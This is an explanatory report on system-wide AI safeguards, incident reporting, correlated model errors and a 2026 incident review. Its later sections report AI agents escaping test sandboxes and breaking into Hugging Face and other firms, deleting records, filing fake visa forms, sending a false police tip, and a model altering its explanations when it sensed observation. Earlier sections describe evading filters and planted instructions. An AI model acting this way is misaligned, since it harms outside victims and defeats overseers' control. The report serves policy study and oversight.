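# System-wide safeguards for AI, and how they compare with each firm's own safety practices

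## What is a system-wide safeguard, and how does it differ from a firm's own?

A system-wide safeguard for artificial intelligence is an institution, rule or shared facility that works across many AI companies. A firm-level safeguard is a measure that one company applies to its own models, products or staff. In air travel, for example, an airline trains its own pilots, while a public investigator examines accidents at every airline and publishes the causes. AI companies have built many safeguards of their own since 2023. Far fewer system-wide safeguards exist, and in late 2026 California and the US federal government were still designing others.

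### From one model to thousands of products

A model is a trained neural network, a very large file of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The company that trains it is the developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use. Most deployers don't train models themselves. A bank or hospital, for example, builds its product on a developer's model, which it either rents access to over the internet or downloads. A model is called open-weight if its developer has released the file for anyone to run. Developers are also deployers when they sell a chatbot under their own name.

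An AI product includes more than the model. Brundage's *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* lists some of the other parts: filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as a web browser, limits on new accounts, and the "system prompt", a set of standing instructions about how to behave. Two products that use the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

The product is increasingly an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction. According to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations. A change to one widely used model can reach every product that depends on it.

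The essay *The factory gate fallacy* argues that a few laboratories cannot make a model safe and ship it finished, because safety depends on the surroundings in which the model runs. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The tool had no technical fault, but it had inherited the bias of past hiring decisions, and the employer used it without meaningful oversight.

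### What a firm does for itself

Before releasing a model, a developer tests its capabilities and its conduct. On capabilities, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that a model from August 2025 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, and one from that November scored 76%. On conduct, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports results from an internal OpenAI benchmark of computer use. The share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model departed from what its operator wanted, fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. Such figures need some care, because OpenAI also found that Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and altered its written explanations to suit the study.

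A developer uses its test results to apply its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these frameworks. All twelve include deployment safeguards, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Each company writes its own conditions, judges whether its models meet them, and can revise them. Anthropic has revised its conditions since METR's count.

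Developers usually publish a system card at release, which describes the tests, their results and the protections in place. The card may soon be out of date. Brundage notes that OpenAI's card for Deep Research, its research agent, covers an early version, and that OpenAI is not required to keep the product the same under that name.

Further protections operate once customers have access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, describes the common ones along with their weak points:

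- Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo this.
- Filters, often smaller AI models, read inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. A user can sometimes get past them by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.
- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of use, and human reviewers take the doubtful cases. Reviewers judge ambiguity better than software does, but they are slow and they read private material.
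- In a staged release, a small group of partners gets the model first and the public later, so that the developer can watch for trouble at each step.
- Sandboxing confines a model to a closed computing environment with limited access to networks and files.

This kind of monitoring can uncover a lot of misuse. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, Anthropic's 154-page threat report of September 2026 documented nine months of it. But the developer still decides what to include in such a report.

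When the protections fail, the company turns to its own incident response. The fullest official description of good practice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Its ten voluntary practices concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. If an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden text, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they fall outside this definition. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

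The operator limits what the agent can reach, watches for activity outside the task, preserves the evidence and shuts the agent down. Before restarting the agent, the operator checks that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Some firms have gone further on disclosure. OpenAI published a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six initial reports, according to its *Research and releases*.

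Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' guidance leaves the victims of an incident dangerously exposed. The objection is partly fair, because the guidance's ten practices are addressed mainly to the organisation that runs the agent, which is free to ignore them. But the practices do include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outsiders to report.

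### The six functions of the system-wide level

A system-wide safeguard differs from a firm's own because it works across companies. It has six functions, and a firm can manage part of each one alone.

| Function | What a firm can do alone | What needs an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | It can watch its own models, accounts and products for odd behaviour. | Someone must pool signals from many firms to find patterns too faint for any one of them. |
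| Report | It can record its incidents and near misses and disclose those it chooses. | Someone must receive reports on equal terms from all firms, including those that would rather keep quiet. |
| Investigate | It can trace a cause through its own logs and staff. | Someone must gather evidence from several companies and reach findings that none of them controls. |
| Spread the lesson | It can repair its own product and publish an account. | Someone must get the warning to every firm with the same weakness and check that they act on it. |
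| Set a common minimum | It can adopt a standard and demand it of its suppliers. | Someone must hold competitors to the same floor. |
| Slow or stop | It can delay or withdraw its own model. | Someone must be able to halt a model whose developer refuses, or several developers' models together. |

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company could therefore file every report the law requires without its competitors learning anything from them.

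A willing firm can take some safety measures by itself, such as reporting incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model could not load a practice version of a US government form. The model found the real form on a live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and only afterwards a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a process for such reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, finds that existing regimes do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry.

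In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and allow it to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers an economic explanation for why companies have not built more system-wide safeguards themselves. It argues that firms' policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. The cost of that capacity falls on whoever pays for it, while the benefit is spread over everyone, so each firm invests too little. This is a familiar argument about public goods, and it does not assume bad faith. Even the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls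 for independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify their safe deployment.

The boundary between the two levels is not always clear. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, obliges large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The obligation is system-wide, but each firm writes its own framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that regulators look at a developer's activities as a whole, including its defences against insiders, and suggests total yearly spending on AI research or computing power as a possible trigger. Such a regulator would see much more than one that tested single models, but it could still examine companies one at a time without considering what they have in common.

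### Two borrowed terms

"Macro safety infrastructure" is a descriptive label for this upper level and has no settled definition. The closest existing idea is the distinction in finance between microprudential rules, which aim to keep each bank sound, and macroprudential rules, which aim to keep the whole financial system stable. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies this distinction to AI. He classes capability tests and safety frameworks as microprudential, because each concerns a single model or release, and finds the macroprudential side underdeveloped. In his example, someone discovers a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety training, that works on one company's agent. The same jailbreak may work on similar agents elsewhere before any one company can respond through its own review.

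Mehta proposes scoring each model by its training compute, its autonomy and its reach, meaning the share of downstream systems and users it could affect. A public coordinator would then combine the scores across laboratories, which shifts attention from the individual firm to the whole system. The proposal has not been implemented, and it covers only systems that developers use internally.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In finance it is the risk that the whole system fails, for instance because many institutions share one weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses it in that sense. In the EU AI Act it means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. A model that helped one group build a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense even if it caused no chain of company failures. Researchers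 sometimes use the term more broadly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, includes effects on the labour market and the environment.

There is also some disagreement about which system needs protecting. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* treats AI as amplifying existing risks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and argues that societies have long spent too little on resilience against them. If that is right, some of the most useful system-wide safeguards would have little to do with AI companies.

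### One fault in 200 companies

Suppose that 200 companies use agents built on the same model to pay their invoices. After the developer updates the model, the agents sometimes pay an invoice twice if the bank's confirmation is late, and record only one payment. The developer didn't catch this in testing because confirmations in the test environment always arrived immediately.

Suppose also that each company makes about five double payments a month through ordinary error, and that the fault adds two. If the errors are independent, the monthly count normally varies by about 2.2, the square root of five. A month with seven double payments therefore looks only slightly worse than usual.

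With firm-level safeguards only, most of the 200 recover the money and don't investigate further. A few careful ones trace the cause, add their own check and perhaps tell the developer. The developer handles requests from all 200 but cannot see their accounts, and each request looks normal. If enough complaints reach the same team, a competent developer will find the fault, fix it and write to its customers, perhaps quickly. But the letter will not reach a rival developer whose model has the same defect because it trained in the same faulty environment, and no one outside the first developer can check its explanation.

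If deployers reported such errors to a shared body in a common format, the body would expect 1,000 double payments a month across the 200 companies, with a normal variation of about 32, and would count 1,400. Even if the companies reported only one case in ten, it would expect 100, give or take 10, and receive 140, which is still hard to attribute to chance. The excess would begin on the date of the update. The body would warn all 200 companies and ask other developers to test their models with late confirmations. Investigators would compare the developer's logs with those of the deployers and the banks, and the late-confirmation test would become part of the common minimum. If the developer refused to withdraw the update, an authority with the necessary power could order it to switch off the payment function until the fault was repaired.

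The arrangement depends heavily on who has to report. In this case deployers hold the evidence, so a duty that bound only developers would miss most of it. The division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users remains unsettled in practice, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems.

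It also matters that a company can recover a double payment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* models a bad update as a common shock that hits every user of a system at once. In that model, if the resulting event is irreversible, no amount of monitoring or intervention changes the probability that it eventually happens; only structural measures taken beforehand do. Pooled reports would come too late for faults of that kind, so protection would depend on the common minimum and the power to hold back a release.

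## Which AI failures can no single firm see or prevent?

The double payments went unnoticed because each of the 200 companies saw only a few of them. Firm-level safeguards can also fall short for five other reasons. A company may see a danger but have little reason to pay to fix it, because other people would bear most of the loss. It may share a hidden fault with its competitors, or see only one side of an exchange between its own agent and someone else's. Misuse may involve several providers at once. And a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has released for download. Researchers have measured shared faults far more thoroughly than the other four problems.

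### Costs that fall on outsiders

Suppose a fault in an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, of which $1 million falls on the company that runs the agent and $9 million on other people. A repair would cost $50,000 a year and prevent an expected loss of $100,000 a year, so it is worth making. But the company would save only $10,000 a year. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality.

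Liability law can correct this. If a court would make the company pay the full $10 million, the company would buy the repair. Liability works best when victims can trace the loss to its source, and less well when the harm is spread thinly over many people or nobody can tell that an AI system was involved. Terren gives the example of social media recommender systems, which hold users' attention as their designers intended but, in his account, also amplify polarisation and misinformation. He doesn't measure the effect, and researchers disagree about its size.

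In a more direct case from the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without sufficient safeguards. As Matias and Zhang recount, its models compromised the systems of another AI company, which had no say in how carefully OpenAI set up the test.

### One fault in many firms

In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. If 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one fails each year, whether or not their faults are related. Related faults make it more likely that many fail at once.

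| | All faults independent | A tenth of each firm's risk comes from a shared fault | All firms share one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody fails | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail together | about 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

No deployer can tell from its own 1% chance of failure which column it is in. Past experience doesn't help much either, because when firms all share one fault, none of them fails in 99 years out of 100. In the middle column, even a small shared component makes a joint failure of ten or more firms about 13,000 times as likely as it would be with independent faults.

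The best-known recent example, which did not involve AI, is the faulty update that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software runs on computers in many large organisations, and Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, fewer than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike's review found that a bug in its checking software had let the faulty file through, and that the company had not been releasing files of this type in stages. Some customers had sensibly set the software to delay installing new versions, but that setting did not cover this type of file.

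Deployers that rent the same AI model depend on its developer in much the same way, and financial regulators have warned about this dependence. Firms could use different models, but how much that helps depends on whether those models make different mistakes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which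 suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked models to judge which of two answers was better, a task developers increasingly give to one model when training another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different provider, judged 91 to 93% of 400 answer pairs correctly. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

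The paper converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation doesn't help much, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8 here. A company that checks one leading model with two others therefore gets much less independent evidence than it might expect.

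Models also make the same mistakes in specialised fields. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure matters most for common-cause failure, but it rests on only those 17 problems, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

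When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the errors of weaker models, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on their main dataset, so questions that are hard for everyone don't seem to explain most of it. Other results are more encouraging for model diversity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that most models deviated from the expected answers in very similar ways across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated, at 0.12. For small models that estimated quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.91 between two runs of one model and 0.59 between different models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones.

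Switching models therefore gives partial protection against shared blind spots. It should protect much better against a bad update or an outage, which normally affects only one provider's customers. The correlations make the first column of the 100-deployer calculation hard to defend, but they cannot simply be put into that calculation, because none of these studies observed failures in deployed products.

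### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make similar decisions. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of a single variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the basic theory in 2021. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, firms that adopt the same algorithm make the same errors, so they can end up worse off as a group even if that algorithm is the best available to each of them. No firm has a reason to switch alone, because it would get a worse algorithm.

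Most of the evidence concerns hiring. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models from ten providers which of two applicants to call back for a vacancy. They tested each model in its base version, which has only learned to predict text, and again after post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called them back less than half the time. Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, the share averaged 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

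Much of that overall rise is fairly benign. The post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications, so they agreed more often on who was the weaker applicant. Even ten flawless judges would exclude about half of all applicants by this measure, because one applicant must lose each comparison. The age gap is more worrying because an employer that audited its own model might find a modest penalty for older applicants, but could not see that other employers' models were rejecting the same people. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run standard audits that measure how far different firms' biases overlap.

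Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been poor fits for the job.

Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that the worry is overstated. If there are three candidates for two jobs, one candidate will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm, so monoculture changes who is left out but not how many. It may even make discrimination easier to detect, since there is only one ranking to examine. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a diverse set of algorithms draws on more information and gives unusual candidates more of a chance, although a single system that combined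 many algorithms might keep those advantages.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms create unemployment. But the reply depends on there being a fixed number of places, so that one person's loss is another's gain. Payment errors, outages and security holes are different, because nobody gains when 100 firms fail together.

### Agents from different companies

Two agents can each do what their owners asked and still produce a bad result together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

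*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how agents can miscoordinate when they use the same word with different meanings. A supplier's agent might send a "deadline" meaning the dispatch date, which the buyer's agent reads as the delivery date. Each company's log would look correct. If the buyer's agent then makes a binding commitment to a third company, the buyer can't reverse it alone. It has to rely on that company's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which take much longer than the agents did.

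AI agents can come into conflict over a shared resource. Several energy companies' agents, for example, might each draw a reasonable amount of water from one reservoir and together run it down. Agents can also collude without an agreement. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical pricing agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents generally weakened this effect, but a difference in model size could strengthen it because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. Each seller would see only healthy profits, so someone would need data from both to notice the pattern.

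Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read. The count doesn't show how many attempts worked. The report also cites an experiment in which one persuasive hostile agent cut the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

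A company can limit what its own agents may do and require human approval for large commitments, but it cannot inspect the other side's agents or set one meaning of "deadline" for a whole market. According to Reid and colleagues, those controls have to come from the shared platform or, on the open internet, from collective standards that are still immature.

### Misuse spread over several providers

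Someone who wants help with a harmful project can split their requests among several companies. If each provider reviews an account after five suspicious requests, a user can make four at each of five providers, 20 in total, without being reviewed. If one provider bans the user, they can still continue with another that lets them open an account.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that two models together could produce harmful results far more often than either could alone, so testing each model separately would miss the danger. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that some of the malicious operations it had disrupted were using several companies' models. How common this is remains unclear because each provider sees only its own part of an operation.

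### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs, because the model runs on users' own machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. The developer also cannot suspend an account or switch off a copy. It can publish a repaired version, but users have to choose to install it, and anyone who wants the old behaviour can keep the old file.

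Matias and Zhang also describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, which showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next) that could adapt its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months on its general capabilities index. The lag may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill, and it changes with each major release. Because the lag is only months, restrictions on a closed model can delay the spread of a capability but probably not prevent it.

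Open release also has safety advantages. A downloaded model doesn't change until its owner changes it, so a faulty update cannot reach every user at once. Outsiders can also examine the model. Bone and colleagues could compare models before and after post-training only because the developers had released both versions.

### What fast deployment changes

Fast deployment makes all of this worse because more people are using the product by the time anyone finds a fault. If the number of users doubles every week and a fault takes eight weeks to find, the product has 256 times as many users when the fault is found as it had at release. If the fault takes four weeks to find, the product has 16 times as many.

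Rare faults are especially hard to catch in advance. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, had over four million users within weeks, according to Matias and Zhang. If each user ran one task a day, such a fault would occur about four times a day, probably affecting people who don't know each other.

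An update to an established product is even riskier because it can reach every user at once, with no period of growth in which to notice problems. Releasing it in stages restores some of that time. But a fast release can also repair a fault for every user at once, and delay leaves users exposed to any security hole the update was meant to close.

### Is adoption slow enough to contain the danger?

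People who see AI as a normal technology expect high-stakes uses to spread slowly and unevenly. If they are right, there may be time to find most faults while few people depend on the systems. Reid and colleagues' industry consultations in mid-2026 partly support this view. Companies mostly used agents for internal work that staff could review, or for narrow customer-facing tasks under strict limits. Few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The consultations covered only some firms, but they suggest that failures between companies' agents are still mainly a future problem.

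Other figures suggest faster adoption. Bone and colleagues cite UK surveys in which 62% of companies use AI for hiring, a high-stakes use for applicants, though the figure doesn't show how often a person makes the final decision. Matias and Zhang report that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were built for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. People may not regularly use the tools they download, however. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets an agent complete purchases for some bank customers.

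The evidence therefore supports slow adoption for some uses but not others. Slow adoption also gives less protection against common-cause failure than against failures between agents, because a bank and a hospital may adopt AI years apart, for different tasks, and still rent the same model.

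## Did the AI incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

Most of the incidents did not have to be reported. By Parnes's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which their agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half of these reached an outside party. Parnes, whose company sells security services, puts the real number at over 80. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly required a report and that none of the cases clearly met the definitions in state law. European law may have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the EU's AI Office has opened an investigation into it.

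### The main cases and their dates

All dates in the table are in 2026. "Detection" means detection by the developer.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | Mid-September | By 23 September | OpenAI |
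| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth intrusion by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model and US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model and the Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
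| Google model and three companies | May | Unclear, perhaps July | Unclear | About September | The Wall Street Journal |

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, an unreleased research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment that was not meant to have internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and had already reported the intrusion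 to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to look at its agents, and on 20 July it connected their activity with the intrusion and told Hugging Face. The "ten days" in the Tom's Hardware headline run from the start of the attack, which roughly matches OpenAI's dates.

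OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. METR and a second research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The May and June warnings fell outside that period.

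The Australian case took longer to become known. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and to three other systems, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. Fischer and Presta put the delay at a month, counting from OpenAI's discovery, while Parnes puts it at 84 days, counting from the breach. OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox, and later apologised for completing its internal investigation before sharing any findings. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the privacy consequences minor and said that the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

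OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three intrusions by the next day. In one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic at first contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

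In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed. It also reported that the model in the database case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models mistook the real internet for a simulation. It now said that it had made too strong a claim about what the models believed, and that their reasoning had been biased and their conduct reckless. The July report helped the victims because it came quickly, but anyone who relied on it alone would have underestimated the problem. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

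All four intrusions happened in test environments built by one contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company noticed until the July review that they did. This was a small common-cause failure, because one supplier's configuration exposed four different models.

Anthropic's next disclosures, on 9 October, concerned milder cases, including the 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. Accounts disagree over when the model filed them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the forms to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. The table uses MeriTalk's dates because MeriTalk cites a newspaper that did its own reporting on the case,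 whereas PJ Media is an opinion site. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. If PJ Media's dates are right, most of the forms had gone unnoticed for over a year by then.

The police tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It submitted a form on a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description near the scene. PJ Media reports that a spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

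Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests at an outside laboratory. Parnes reports that Google took about four months to confirm the break-ins. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Both figures can be right if Google learned of the break-ins around July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing theirs.

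Organisations with no commercial stake in the model made some cases public. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Transluce, a research laboratory, found traces of a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that it presumed were OpenAI's. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that finding, along with OpenAI's admission that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

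Of the victims in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have detected an intrusion before the developer did. Its notice helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. That may be too harsh, because nobody knows what a later routine check would have found, but Anthropic did begin its review two days after OpenAI went public. If Hugging Face had not published, several of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

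### The reporting laws

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, too late to cover any of the cases above.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
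| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | DIGIT, the new state office that administers the act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

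Illinois has a similar law, Senate Bill 315, which also starts in 2027. It uses the 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition, but also requires independent audits. New York's act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state by 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reports. A developer that operates in all three states will have two deadlines for reporting much the same event.

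The American definitions are narrow because the legislators were mainly concerned with disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's definitions don't cover a break-in in which a company loses some private code and spends a week on repairs.

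The European definition covers more kinds of harm but still requires the harm to be serious. The Act doesn't set a number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission has issued guidance that treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding, so a developer could follow the text of the Act and contest the Commission's reading in court.

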